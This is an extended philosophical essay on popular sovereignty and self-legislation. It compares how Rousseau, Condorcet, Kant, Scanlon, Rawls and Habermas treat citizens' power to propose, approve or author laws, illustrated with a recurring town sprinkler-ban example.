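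Suppose most residents of a town want to exempt private wells from the sprinkler ban, but only the selectmen can propose this. On Cohen's account, the residents can still elect selectmen who will propose it. This gives them some control over the agenda, but the control is crude, because they might have to remove selectmen they otherwise like in order to change one clause. Verli thinks Cohen is correct but has not fully answered those who see the restriction as a limit on popular sovereignty. Verli thinks Rousseau expected ordinary citizens to take an active and routine part in both legislation and government. The Letters strongly support this about the supervision of government, but the evidence about legislation is weaker, since Rousseau allows the magistrates to block proposals for new laws.

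### Four theories of the popular vote

Later writers who wanted to turn Rousseau's principles into institutions had to decide how often the people should act and who should choose the question. McKay compares four answers.

The historian Richard Tuck thinks that Rousseau's sovereign can "sleep" for long periods, with citizens voting on the constitution and other fundamental matters and leaving lesser decisions to their agents. This reading builds on Rousseau's distinction between sovereign and government, and it makes popular sovereignty possible in a large country, because people could vote once every few decades. However, Jeffrey Lenowitz and Melissa Schwartzberg conclude that Rousseau's sovereign must at least be "a very light sleeper", because he says that the stronger a government is, the more often the sovereign should show itself, and he points out that the Roman people met almost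 every week.

Nineteenth-century advocates of direct legislation took nearly the opposite view. The socialist Moritz Rittinghausen wanted to abolish the special bodies that draft bills and submit them to the people. Victor Considerant, who held similar views, called the initiative the most precious prerogative of sovereignty. They shared Rousseau's fear that representatives would take over the people's power but rejected his separation of sovereign and government. Spector explains that Rousseau did not want the whole people to govern, partly because dealing with particular cases would bring private interests into their decisions and corrupt them as lawmakers.

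Supporters of Napoleon Bonaparte also invoked Rousseau to argue that one leader could embody the general will if the people approved him in a plebiscite, a vote on a question that the government chooses. Bonaparte rewrote the question that his Council of State had recommended. McKay rejects this reading of Rousseau because Rousseau wanted the people's votes to protect them against a government that seized their power, which requires a real chance to say no. A ruler who chooses the question and the timing can instead use the vote to make the seizure look legitimate.

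McKay thinks the best account comes from Condorcet, who devised the jury theorem. In a 1793 draft constitution for France, Condorcet proposed a "censure of the people". A citizen who wanted to change a law, make a new one or challenge an official act would collect fifty signatures. The local assembly would then have to consider the request. If it won enough support, it would pass to the other assemblies of the district, then to those of the region, and finally to the national legislature.

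If the legislature refused to consider the proposal, all the local assemblies would vote on the same question. If they agreed with the legislature, the proposal would fail. If they disagreed, the voters would have to replace the legislature, and the new one would decide whether to take up the proposal, again subject to review by the assemblies. Representatives could still do most of the legislative work, but they could not keep a popular proposal off the agenda indefinitely.

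This goes further than Rousseau did, since he let Geneva's government refuse proposals for new laws. McKay replies that Rousseau's objection was practical. Rousseau feared that any individual could keep the legislature constantly busy, whereas Condorcet's citizens would need a great deal of support before the whole country had to vote. This is a good argument that Rousseau could have accepted the censure, but it does not show that he already held such a view.

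### Acting without the proposer's permission

All four theories require some kind of popular vote, at least on fundamental matters. They differ on whether the people must also be able to act when those who control the agenda would prefer them not to.

*The Social Contract* contains a limited power of this kind. In III.13 Rousseau says that the people must have regular assemblies that meet on a fixed date without a summons and that nobody can cancel or postpone. In III.18 he says that these assemblies must open with two separate votes, first on whether to keep the present form of government and then on whether to leave it in the hands of those who now run it. The government therefore cannot prevent the meeting or keep its own dismissal off the agenda.

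Apart from these regular assemblies, Rousseau considers a meeting unlawful unless the appropriate magistrates called it. McKay quotes a later book in which Putterman concludes that *The Social Contract* never lets the people "freely and regularly convene themselves". Putterman thinks they can do so in an emergency, but does not explain how. The political theorist Robin Douglass argues that a people which meets only when the government calls it is not really sovereign. The fixed dates partly reconcile these positions, because the people can meet on them without the government's permission, although they cannot choose the dates.

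The readings do not all agree even on this. On Tuck's reading, the sovereign might vote at scheduled intervals, or only when the government decides that circumstances are exceptional enough. Bonaparte's supporters left the initiative entirely to the ruler. Their view is the hardest to reconcile with the texts, since Rousseau devised the regular assemblies to stop governments from taking over the people's power.

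Geneva's history suggests why Rousseau wanted an assembly date that the government could not change. In the seventh Letter, he recalls that the city restored its periodic General Councils in 1707, but only one ever met, and it met to abolish them. A people who could only veto laws might ratify every law, as Rousseau demanded, and still be as dependent as the Genevans if they had no guaranteed occasion to dismiss whoever wrote the proposals.

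## Kant's test: laws the people could have agreed to

Rousseau thought that only the assembled people could make a law, and concluded that very few nations had laws. Kant lived under the kings of Prussia, where no such assembly existed. He kept the idea that law must come from the people's will, but under his best-known test a law only has to be one the people could have agreed to, and they don't have to vote on it. He seems to require more in his later writings, and scholars disagree about how much more.

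### Moral and political self-legislation

Kant has two theories of self-legislation, which are easy to confuse. The first, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is about individual duty. Moral laws bind people because their own reason gives them those laws, so no king or priest can make an act right by commanding it. Each person can work out their duty alone. Someone who wants to borrow money on a false promise to repay it should ask whether they could will that everyone did the same. They could not, because nobody would then believe such promises.

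Kant's political theory covers only outward conduct. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he defines right as the restriction of each person's freedom so that it fits with everyone else's under a general law. The law can force people to comply, but it does not require any particular motive. A household that turns off its sprinkler only to avoid a fine has done everything the law requires. Møller (2025) points out in *Kant and Fichte on Freedom and Citizens' Assent* that Kant thought even a nation of devils could establish a state.

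The two theories share the idea of a law that all give to all. Møller cites Pauline Kleingeld's finding that Kant first described moral autonomy in 1784, in lectures on natural law, and took the language from politics. In the *Groundwork*, each person legislates as a member of an imagined community in which everyone is a legislator. A person's own reasoning can show them a duty, but it cannot produce a statute, because a statute lets officials coerce other people. Kant holds that nobody can decide for someone else without risking injustice, so "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth".

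Kant's moral theory may even have depended on his political theory. Baiasu (2023) notes in *How Far Do We Self‑legislate?* that autonomy, at first Kant's supreme moral principle, gradually disappeared from his later texts. According to Kleingeld, this happened because Kant came to think that just legislation required citizens' actual consent through representatives, and a person reasoning alone no longer resembled a just legislator.

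### The possible-consent test

Kant denies that people ever made the kind of agreement that earlier writers had often called the social contract, or that they needed to. For him, the "original contract" is an idea of reason that obliges legislators to make only laws that the united will of a whole people could have produced. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, but if they could, everyone has a duty to consider it just, even when the people would probably refuse it if asked.

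This last condition distinguishes the test from a ratification vote. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Møller quotes, also distinguishes the test from asking what ideally rational people would choose. Kant asks only whether agreement is possible. A water ban starting in June and one starting in July would both pass, whichever one rational people might prefer.

Kant argues that a law making some families a hereditary ruling class fails the test, because being born is not something a person does and so cannot put anyone in a lower legal position. The jurist Justus Möser objected that a people might choose to have a hereditary nobility. *Does the Kantian state dominate?* (Gregory, 2023) recounts Kant's reply that the contract concerns what people ought to agree to, not what they will agree to. A law the people "could" agree to is therefore one that free and equal people could accept without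 contradicting their own status, not just one we can imagine them accepting. This makes the test stricter than it first appears, but it also means that the result depends largely on the principle of equality and rather little on the imagined agreement.

Kant applies the test to a war tax. Suppose a king taxes every estate at 5 per cent to pay for a war that most of his subjects think pointless. Kant says they cannot call the tax unjust on that ground, because the war might be unavoidable and they have no right to judge whether it is. If the king instead takes 10 per cent from some estate owners and nothing from others of the same class, the tax fails the test, because a whole people could never agree to divide the burden that way.

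A rule that burdened only the 50 households with private wells is a hard case for Kant, as it was for Rousseau. Closing only the Harpers' well would fail for the same reason as the selective tax. A rule for all 50 households might pass, since it treats everyone in the class alike. But Kant gives no method for deciding what counts as a class, so a legislator who wants to burden a minority could try to define a class that contains only that minority.

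The test also limits the people themselves. In *An Answer to the Question*, the 1784 essay usually known as *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant considers whether a church assembly could bind its members, and through them the people, to a fixed creed for all time. He asks, "Can a people impose such a law on itself?" and answers that it cannot, because no generation may stop the next from correcting its mistakes. Such an agreement would be void even if parliaments ratified it. He does allow a temporary creed, as long as people may criticise it in print. The same reasoning would seem to rule out a vote by which a people gave up all its later votes.

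### How Frederick II could pass

Because the test concerns a law's content, it does not matter who wrote the law or whether anyone voted on it, and a monarch can apply the test alone. In the 1784 essay, Kant says a monarch's authority to make law rests on uniting the people's collective will in his own. He praises Frederick II of Prussia for prescribing nothing in religion, and sums up the king's attitude as "Argue as much as you want and about what you want, but obey!"

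A law does not pass Kant's test just because the ruler means well. Kant says that a paternal government, which treats its subjects like children and decides how they ought to be happy, is the greatest despotism imaginable. A king could ban sprinklers in a drought to keep the wells from running dry, but he could not ban wine merely because he thought his subjects would be happier sober.

Very little happens to a ruler who fails the test. Subjects may complain publicly, and Kant calls this "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights. But they may not resist, even if the ruler has broken the original contract, because somebody would then have to judge between ruler and people, and that judge would be a second head of state. Kant's subjects must therefore pay a tax even if they can explain why it is unjust, whereas the Genevans could at least vote down a new one.

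Kant regarded this arrangement as temporary. In a later book he says that monarchs have a provisional duty to govern in a republican spirit even while they rule as autocrats. They should treat the people according to laws that a people of mature reason would give itself, even though they do not ask for its consent. A king who abolished the nobles' tax exemptions by decree would be governing in this spirit.

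*The Contest of Faculties* (1798) also explains why good treatment is not enough. Kant says that no ruler has ever dared to declare openly that the people have no rights against him, because this would rouse all his subjects, even if they had lived like well-fed sheep under a kind master. Free beings cannot be content with comforts that others provide, because they also care about the principle on which they receive them. Kant adds that they should claim a government in which the people share in making the laws. But he denies that the subjects of a monarchy have a right to change their constitution, so reform has to come from the ruler.

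### "Could have" and "has"

Kant defines freedom under law in two ways. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), it means obeying only those external laws to which "I could have given my consent". In §46 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), the citizen's lawful freedom means "obeying no other law than that to which he has given his assent". If Frederick had decreed an equal war tax without asking anyone, his subjects would have been free by the 1795 definition but not by the 1797 definition, taken literally.

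The argument in §46 also seems to need actual consent. Kant says that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people, because people can wrong others but cannot wrong themselves by what they decide about themselves. He therefore wants the people to make the law so that it cannot do anyone an injustice, whereas Rousseau wanted them to make it so that they would obey only themselves. But possible consent does not usually prevent an injustice. A surgeon who operates on someone without asking cannot defend this by saying that the patient could have agreed.

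Møller offers a way to resist this conclusion. The German word in §46 is *Beistimmung*, which Kant also uses for agreement with a judgement of taste. Møller reads it as agreement among people rather than permission for something otherwise forbidden, which is what a patient's consent gives. Møller adds that Kant does not specify in §46 whether the assent must be explicit, or whether it applies to each law or only to living under a legal order. This reading weakens the comparison with the surgeon, but it does not explain why Kant wrote "has given" when he had written "could have given" two years earlier.

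Kant goes further in §52, where he says that any true republic "is and can only be a system representing the people", in which the united citizens act through their deputies. He adds that existing governments must gradually become such republics. The Blog of the APA's *Kant and Democracy* (2025) reads this as a departure from the defence of autocracy in *Perpetual Peace* and concludes that Kant's considered view favours representative democracy.

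*Why Does Kant Think that Democracy Is Necessarily Despotic?* (2023) notes that Kant accepts Rousseau's principle that a legitimate law must be one to which everyone could in principle consent. Yet Kant held that a true republic must have representatives, whereas Rousseau held that a people with representatives is no longer free. By "democracy" Kant meant a state in which all the people also carry out the laws. He called this despotic because "all" can then decide against one person who disagrees, so the decision is not really made by all.

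Kant asks for something close to ratification on one subject, war. The *Doctrine of Right* says that citizens must give their free assent, through their representatives, to every particular declaration of war. Gregory treats this as evidence that Kant wanted actual consent. Møller replies that this is an exceptional case, in which the state asks people to risk their lives, and that Kant says only that we must regard the people as having voted for the war. Even on Gregory's reading, the citizens' deputies would vote on the war rather than the citizens themselves.

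### The people who could not vote

Most people in Kant's state would not even have chosen a deputy. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant gives the vote only to adult men who are their own masters and have some property, which can include a skill. A wig-maker, who sells a product, qualifies, but a barber, who sells his labour, does not. The same rule excludes servants, shop assistants and the man who chops Kant's firewood. Kant admits the line is hard to draw. In the *Doctrine of Right* he calls those without a vote "passive" citizens. He says the laws must respect their freedom and equality too, and let anyone work their way up to active citizenship, though he gives women no vote.

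Kant worried about dependence. A servant who could lose his place might vote as his employer wished, in effect giving the employer a second vote. *Kant's republican account of citizenship* (2025) acknowledges the sexist and classist prejudice in the distinction, but argues that Kant also had the republican aim of securing laws that are not arbitrary by relying on citizens able to contest domination. This may explain Kant's motive, but it does not justify the exclusion. A secret ballot would protect the servant's independence better than taking away his vote, and dependent people probably have the most to fear from laws their employers write.

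The exclusion also makes it harder to take §46 literally. The barber has not assented to any law, himself or through a deputy he chose. If he is free under law at all, it must be because he could have agreed to the laws. Kant's state therefore requires actual consent from active citizens but only possible consent from everyone else.

### Whether passing the test is enough

Arthur Ripstein, whose *Force and Freedom* (2009) influenced many recent interpreters, holds that a law is legitimate as long as the people could have consented to it. According to Gregory, Ripstein thinks the state acts for a public purpose when it secures everyone's independence from everyone else, and what matters is that it keeps to this purpose.

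Gregory objects that a kindly slave master could do the same. The master might interfere with the slaves only to stop them from harming one another, but they would still be slaves, because the master could treat them differently tomorrow. Dividing the power would not help, since a slave with three owners who must all agree is still a slave. Gregory also borrows the philosopher Rainer Forst's example of a machine that always wills the public purpose and issues laws that nobody may question, and concludes that it too would dominate people.

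A vote does not obviously solve the problem either. One vote decides an election only if the others tie, and Gregory compares this to a master who promises to do what the slave wants if a tossed coin lands on its edge. Gregory's solution is to read Kant as requiring agreement, which is more than a share of control. The voting citizens, ideally all of them, must actually consent to the laws. Since they will rarely be unanimous, the original contract also commits everyone to accept majority decisions.

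This last step undoes much of the argument. Citizens who lose a vote have consented only to majority rule, not to the law itself, and only in a contract that Kant says never took place. Their consent is again the kind that Gregory found inadequate in Ripstein. Gregory's reading still requires an actual vote, which Ripstein's does not, and the people who lose it can try again.

Other readers also think Kant requires the people to legislate. The political theorist Ingeborg Maus gave the best-known democratic interpretation. Kleingeld argues that Ripstein's side relies mainly on Kant's early statements. In the 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, George Pavlakos reaches a democratic conclusion from Kant's concept of freedom. He argues that people who test their own conduct morally take others into account but still decide alone, whereas when they set standards for how people may treat one another,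 those others must help author them. His example is a traffic light, which makes crossing the road compatible with everyone's freedom because it represents all who must obey it.

Pavlakos gives a good reason why a wise ruler's private reasoning cannot simply replace the people's. But Pavlakos also finds co-authorship where people have no political institutions, for instance when strangers adjust to one another in a shared space. If pedestrians co-author traffic rules they never voted on, co-authorship in this sense does not settle whether citizens must propose laws, approve them or do neither.

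Some readers deny that Kant's standard requires democracy. *The Kantian case against democracy* (2023) argues that democratic authorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimate government, and may even harm it. Kant clearly agrees that it is not sufficient, since a unanimous vote could not make a hereditary nobility just. It is harder to say whether democratic authorisation is necessary. In *Kant on Sovereignty*, Pinzani (2008) distinguishes the real sovereign, the people, from the actual sovereign, the head of state, because Kant gives the people all legislative authority but does not want them to decide directly.

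Møller defends the possible-consent reading with the example of Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a follower of Kant who argued in 1796 that every citizen must explicitly agree to the constitution. Those who refused had to leave, and those who agreed gave the rulers the power both to make laws and to execute them. In 1808 Fichte proposed an education that would shape the Germans into a single people, which Møller traces to Fichte's need for unanimity. The example is a good warning against requiring everyone to agree to a founding contract, but a much weaker argument against majority votes on ordinary laws, which Fichte did not propose. Møller also concedes that a ruler who consults only an imagined people may ignore what the real one needs.

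It seems best to read Kant as setting one standard for all laws and a further one for a true republic. Every law must pass the test, whoever makes it, but in a true republic the citizens must also legislate through deputies. Until they do, a ruler can govern acceptably by keeping to the test. This reading fits the word "provisional" in the passage on autocrats and the demand for gradual reform in §52. It fits the 1795 definition poorly, and it still leaves the barber without a vote.

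### Scanlon, Rawls and the right to say no

Two later American philosophers turned Kant's idea into tests that give each person's objections more weight. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject". Scanlon is writing about how individuals should treat one another, but his test is easy to apply to laws. Suppose closing the Harpers' well would force them to carry water home every day and let the other 999 households keep slightly greener lawns. The Harpers could reasonably reject the closure, because if everyone watered a little less instead, nobody would bear so heavy a burden. For Scanlon, the 999 small benefits cannot be added together to outweigh the Harpers' complaint.

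Scanlon explained in 1982 why his test is based on what people could reasonably reject rather than what they could reasonably accept. Unusually generous people might, without being unreasonable, accept a terrible burden for the sake of others, so a test of acceptance could allow a law that exploited their generosity. They could just as reasonably refuse the burden, so a test of rejection protects them. Kant's test is open to this problem because he asks whether a people could agree to a law, although his principle of equality would rule out many of the worst cases.

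John Rawls's principle of legitimacy, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), applies mainly to constitutions. It holds that political power is fully proper only when it is exercised under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, "may reasonably be expected to endorse". A citizen who objects to a water rule must therefore still accept it if it was made under a legitimate constitution and is not too unjust. Rawls counts the right to vote and take part in politics among the constitutional essentials. A king who denied his subjects the vote would fail Rawls's test even if each of his laws passed Kant's, because free and equal citizens could not reasonably be expected to endorse that arrangement.

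Scanlon's test gives everyone something like an individual veto, but a hypothetical one that requires a good reason. A neighbour who dislikes the general sprinkler ban because they want a green lawn cannot use it, though in a real vote they could say no for that reason or for none. The Harpers have an excellent reason to reject the closing of their well, but they would lose the vote by 999 to 1. A hypothetical veto can therefore protect a minority that a collective veto would not, and it does not depend on turnout or deadlines.

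The test also doesn't require the citizens to do anything, and this is its weakness as an account of self-legislation. Somebody else has to work out which objections would be reasonable, and that person can make mistakes or cheat. If the king decides that the Harpers have no reasonable objection, they lose their well, however good their reasons are. An actual power to refuse would let the people stop him without persuading him they were right. Habermas, in his own revision of Kant, tried to fix this by requiring the people affected to take part in a real discussion.

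## Habermas: citizens as both authors and addressees of law

Jürgen Habermas thought that Rousseau and Kant both understood that self-legislation requires law to express the people's will and treat everyone fairly, but that neither showed how a modern state could achieve this. In a 2001 essay translated into Spanish as *El Estado democrático de Derecho*, he says that Rousseau tried to secure this by having the people make only general laws, whereas Kant subordinated law to morality.

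Rousseau's solution depends on citizens who vote with the common good in mind. Habermas objects in *Between Facts and Norms* that Rousseau could count on such civic virtue only in a small community with shared customs. In a large state people disagree about religion and have competing economic interests, and a government that needed them all to be virtuous might have to force them to be. Habermas still hopes that citizens will think beyond their own interests, but he adds in the 2001 essay that they can only be asked to do this, not legally required to. Flynn, in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, considers even this a strong demand, because people in modern democracies act more often as clients or consumers than as citizens.

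Kant's test requires less of citizens, but a legislator applying it alone may not know enough to get it right. A king who bans sprinklers on private wells might think only of lawns and never learn that one household lives on the vegetables it waters from its well. Kant also left open which people a law must treat as belonging to the same class. In his 1999 retrospect *Between Facts and Norms: An Author's Reflections*, Habermas answers that the people affected must first argue in public about which differences between them matter. Until they do, he thinks, legislators and judges cannot know what treating like cases alike would mean.

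### The discourse principle and the democratic principle

Habermas therefore replaces the single reasoner with a discussion. His discourse principle holds that norms, or rules of conduct, are valid only if "all persons possibly affected could agree as participants in rational discourses". He means discussions that are public and open to everyone, in which people are sincere, have equal rights to speak, and give way only to better arguments. Real discussions fall short of this standard, but Habermas thinks it is not arbitrary. He derives it from what people unavoidably assume when they argue in good faith, as Ciaran Cronin and Pablo De Greiff explain in their introduction to his *The Inclusion of the Other* (1998).

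The democratic principle applies this idea to law. A statute counts as legitimate only if it "can meet with the assent of all citizens in a discursive process" of legislation, and law must also have set up that process. Citizens can appeal to many kinds of reasons. In arguing about a water ban, they might ask how fast the wells are falling, what sort of town they want to live in, and whether the ban is fair to people who grow their own food. Where they simply want different things, Habermas also accepts a fairly bargained compromise.

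Both principles keep Kant's "could", and Habermas does not expect parliaments to be unanimous. He treats a majority vote as a pause in an argument, so the losers accept the result for now and can try to reverse it later. Unlike Rousseau's outvoted citizens, they do not have to conclude that they were mistaken. But Habermas, unlike Kant, requires that the discussion actually take place. A king's water ban that everyone would have accepted after a full discussion could pass Kant's test and still fail the democratic principle, because nobody held the discussion.

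### How citizens give one another rights

A fair discussion requires rights, and Habermas does not want to derive them from a higher moral law. He imagines a group of people who have freely decided to regulate their life together by law, and who ask which rights they must grant one another to do so legitimately. In the 2001 essay he answers this question in four steps.

1. Modern law forbids certain acts and leaves people free to do the rest for whatever reasons they like. The members therefore need individual liberties, and because all of them must be able to agree, each gets the greatest liberty that everyone else can have too.
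2. Laws apply to a particular community, so the members need rights that settle who belongs to it.
3. A right is worth little to someone who cannot enforce it, so they need equal legal protection, such as access to a court.
4. They also want to make their own laws, so they need equal rights to take part in legislation.

Rights to liberties, membership and legal protection would be enough for a legal order, but they cover people only as users and addressees of law. Rights of political participation also make them its authors.

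So far the group has only worked out what kinds of rights it needs and has not enacted any. It must look at its actual circumstances to give those rights content. Habermas points out that nobody saw a need for data protection until information technology created the problem. *Between Facts and Norms* also includes rights to the living conditions people need to use their other rights.

Joshua Cohen objects that the discourse principle does not imply equal liberty, and that applying it to the form of law cannot produce such a rich list of liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article defends Habermas by arguing that he uses "the form of law" to mean the many features of law in a modern constitutional democracy, not just the rule of law. This is a fair defence, but it suggests that Habermas took some of these liberties from existing democracies rather than deriving them from the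 idea of discussion alone.

### Why rights from a kind ruler are not enough

Liberals have usually put individual rights first, to protect people from majorities, while republicans have put the people's power to make law first. Habermas thinks neither has priority, because each presupposes the other. He uses "private autonomy" for people's freedom to live as they choose within the law, and "public autonomy" for their freedom to take part in making it.

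Public autonomy needs private autonomy partly because elections and parliaments are legal institutions, which cannot exist without people who hold legal rights. Citizens must also be independent enough to use their political rights properly. Kant denied servants the vote out of a similar worry, but Habermas's theory suggests making them independent instead.

It is harder to show that private autonomy needs public autonomy, since a ruler could apparently grant the first without the second. Frederick II let his subjects worship as they liked but gave them no vote. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas concedes that a paternalistic government could confer both liberties and welfare benefits, but he thinks a right to equal liberty is nearly empty until somebody decides what counts as equal. For example, a ruler who has not heard the townspeople argue about it can only guess whether well owners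 should pay the same fine as everyone else or be exempt from the ban because they do not draw on the town's supply.

This argument from knowledge does not settle the matter, because a conscientious ruler could hold hearings and read every complaint. But as *Habermas's Case for Democracy* (2026) notes, Habermas meant more than an empirical claim. Even if the ruler got every detail right, his subjects would owe their rights to his decision and have no say in what he decided next year. However well he treated them, they would only be addressees of the law. To be its authors as well, they must help decide what their rights are.

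### The two-track model

Citizens of a large state cannot all sit in the legislature, and Habermas does not ask them to. He does not defend participatory democracy directly, though readers of his earlier work might have expected him to. Bohman observes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas builds radical democratic principles into the institutions of constitutional democracy. Habermas's model has two tracks, an informal public sphere and a formal political system.

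The informal public sphere is public discussion wherever it takes place, including in newspapers, associations and protest movements. Nobody there can make a binding decision, and Habermas counts this as an advantage. Flynn explains that people under no pressure to decide can explore new problems more freely and test possible solutions against objections. They also live closer to the problems. Parliament can decide but is poor at noticing what is wrong, so it has to take up the problems and reasons that reach it, debate them and turn them into law.

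Habermas wants reasons to pass from the public to lawmakers, not the other way round. If the wells in one valley began to run dry, the households there would know first. They might compare notes, form an association, pay a hydrologist and get the story into a newspaper. Members of parliament would learn from them what the problem was and why it mattered, and would then have to weigh their case against the farmers' and write a bill. If a minister instead decided on a ban and then campaigned to make it popular, there might be a lively debate, but the public would not have shaped the law.

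Habermas accepts in *Between Facts and Norms* that officials and party leaders start most legislation, often with little public discussion. He thinks this is tolerable as long as the public can interrupt this routine when a conflict arises. He gives nuclear power, environmental damage and feminist demands as examples of issues that intellectuals and activists raised before governments did.

### From siege to sluices

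Habermas changed how he pictured the link between the public and the state. In a 1988 lecture, which he later added to *Between Facts and Norms* as an appendix, he compared public debate to a siege. In this image, as the New Statesman (2026) explains it, countless debates in civil society surround the official seats of power, above all parliament. The besiegers want to influence decisions inside but, unlike revolutionaries, do not intend to conquer the place.

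In the main text of the book, Habermas uses a different image, borrowed from the sociologist Bernhard Peters. In this image, public opinion flows from the edges of society towards the centre and enters parliament and the courts through sluices, which stand for democratic and legal procedures. In an interview that appeared in English in *A Berlin Republic* (1997), Habermas called the siege model too defeatist.

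A public that could only resist would fit the siege image fairly well. Besiegers do not write the defenders' orders, but they can deter them from some decisions. Some governments can wait out a refusal, though, as Geneva's usually could. Habermas's besiegers also rely on arguments, and a bare refusal contains none. If voters rejected a water ban, lawmakers would know that most of them disliked the text, but not whether they objected to the fine, the clause on private wells or the whole idea of a ban.

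The sluice model requires more of the public, which has to raise problems that lawmakers had overlooked and give reasons for dealing with them in one way rather than another. People who could only refuse finished laws might still discuss these matters, but they would have no assured way to get their ideas into the next draft. But whoever operates the sluices can keep them shut. The political theorist William Scheuerman complains that Habermas never explains where or how public opinion connects to state power.

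Habermas objected to a merely reactive public long before either image appeared. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his early criticism of two views of politics. Under "decisionism", leaders choose between competing values and the public periodically applauds or disapproves. Under technocracy, leaders follow expert advice towards goals, such as growth, that nobody is supposed to question. Neither view gives public discussion a role. A people that only voted yes or no on experts' drafts would live under a mixture of the two.

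### Who authorised the first procedure?

Under the democratic principle, law must set up the process by which citizens make law. Frank Michelman, an American constitutional lawyer, asked in 1998 where this earlier law gets its legitimacy. A democratic process depends on laws about elections, speech, property, associations and access to the media. If these laws are unfair, the process is unfair too, and citizens can reasonably disagree about whether these laws are fair. To settle this disagreement democratically, they would need another process with its own laws, and so on without end.

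Geneva's assembly, for example, could not have legitimised its exclusion of most inhabitants by voting for it, because the exclusion determined who was in the assembly. Every founding assembly has the same problem, since it cannot authorise the rules under which it first met.

In his 2001 answer to the regress, Habermas proposes that a constitution is a project which later generations carry on. He rejects the alternative of resting the first procedure on objective moral truths as too hard to defend. Later generations inherit the founders' rules and their aim of an association of free and equal people who govern themselves, and they can use the aim to criticise the rules. His example is the United States, where he follows the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman in pointing to periods of intense reform such as the New Deal of the 1930s. People fought over these reforms at the time, but Habermas says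 all sides later came to see that the reforms had made the democratic process itself more legitimate by including marginalised groups.

On this account the regress never ends. Habermas thinks this is acceptable if the process corrects its own mistakes over the long run, even with interruptions and setbacks. It is less clear what makes a change a correction. Later agreement is weak evidence, because the winners of a political struggle have a large influence on how people remember it. Habermas also needs later generations to see themselves as "in the same boat" as the founders. Americans whose ancestors the founders enslaved could reasonably reply that the founders never treated their ancestors as fellow participants in the founding.

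Still, it is probably the best answer available to someone who wants neither a divine lawgiver nor a perfect first assembly. It also means that citizens need more power. If a constitution is democratic because its people can keep correcting it, they must be able to reopen the rules of law-making. Citizens who could only refuse new laws might stop the procedure from getting worse, but they would have to wait for somebody else to improve it.

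### Authors without a people

In his 1999 retrospect, Habermas calls "the people" a notion "too concrete for present circumstances" and detaches popular sovereignty from it. He places sovereignty instead in what he elsewhere calls "subjectless" forms of communication, meaning the whole network of discussions and procedures from which laws emerge. This avoids treating the nation as if it had a single mind, but it is open to the objection that an author must act. If there is no collective people that acts, it is hard to see who the author could be, and calling citizens authors begins to look like a fiction.

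Habermas can reply that individual citizens speak, organise, vote and stand for office, and that he denies only that they act together as a single person. This shows that citizens are active, but not that their activity amounts to authorship. Flynn finds Habermas unclear on this point because he gives two accounts of "communicative power", roughly the force of convictions that people have formed together by discussion. In some passages, citizens generate this power whenever they reach political agreement. In others, they have only influence, which becomes power once it has passed through parliament. If the second set of passages is right, members of parliament seem to write the laws while citizens only advise them.

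The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that reasons from the public steer political decisions at all. This is partly an empirical question, which one could test by asking whether a law would have been different if the public had argued for something else. Habermas wants citizens to be able to understand themselves as authors, but they could be wrong about this. He admits that real power "widely deviates" from his model. It seems to follow that citizens of actual democracies author some of their laws and merely live under others. This conclusion bears on what Cristina Lafont would call blind deference.

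In his last writings on the public sphere, Habermas was more worried that citizens could no longer do their part. *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics* (German 2022, English 2023) deals largely with digital platforms. He argues that platforms have made everyone a potential author, as printing made everyone a potential reader. But it took centuries for most people to learn to read, and he thinks users still have to learn how to write for a public. Newspaper editors select and check what they print and take responsibility for it, but platforms largely do not. Users can then retreat into groups whose members confirm one another's views, and stop thinking of their posts as addressed to all their fellow citizens.

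Habermas argues that although more people speak publicly than ever before, fewer of them may be taking part in the same discussion. He concludes that maintaining media which keep public debate inclusive and thoughtful is a constitutional duty, not merely one policy among others. His earlier two-track account already depended on a healthy public sphere. In his late writings, he adds that citizens could keep every political right on his list and still lose much of their authorship of the law if they no longer share the topics and information they need to use those rights together.

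### The stages citizens must reach

Habermas did not go through the stages of law-making one by one, but his theory implies a fairly definite answer for each.

| Stage | What citizens must be able to do | What others may do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Force a neglected problem onto the agenda, at least when there is a conflict over it | Choose the subjects of routine laws |
| Proposing | Bring problems and possible solutions to lawmakers' attention; they need no right of initiative | Introduce the bill |
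| Drafting | Nothing directly | Write the text |
| Discussing | Take part as equals, in public debate and through elected representatives | Conduct the formal debate |
| Amending | Offer reasons that can still change the text | Make the change |
| Deciding | Elect, with equal votes, those who decide; they need no vote on each law | Pass the law |
| Revising or repealing | Reopen any law by the same route, including the rules of law-making | Enact the new version |

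On Putterman's reading, Rousseau leaves proposing and drafting laws to others and gives the people the final vote. Habermas accepts a final vote by parliament, but his theory requires the public's problems and reasons to enter the process while the law can still be changed. It therefore does not require the people to ratify every law. It mostly requires that they be able to make lawmakers take up a problem, influence a draft and reopen an old law, and a people could ratify every law without having these powers.

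## How someone who drafts nothing can still be an author

Habermas lets parliament write the laws but still wants citizens to see themselves as the laws' authors. Sceptics about democratic autonomy doubt that citizens could be authors even if they wrote every law themselves, because no single citizen can decide a law the way they can decide whom to marry or which career to pursue.

### One vote among millions

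Suppose 10,000 other people vote on a water rule, and each is independently 52 per cent likely to support it. The chance that they split evenly, so that one more vote would decide the result, is about 3 in a million. With millions of voters and the same likelihood of support, it is practically zero.

Niko Kolodny, a prominent sceptic about collective self-rule, therefore looks for the value of democracy elsewhere. As Lovett and Zuehl explain, he holds that unequal political power helps to create a social hierarchy like hereditary caste, and that democracy is valuable because it avoids this. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes Kolodny's current ideal as non-subordination, in which nobody is another's inferior. Kolodny thinks that people who enjoy it also avoid "rule by a will other than one's own", because they have no master rather than because they make the laws.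 Estlund has similar doubts about collective self-rule. He argues that a right to be subject only to one's own will "would also be a right against democracy".

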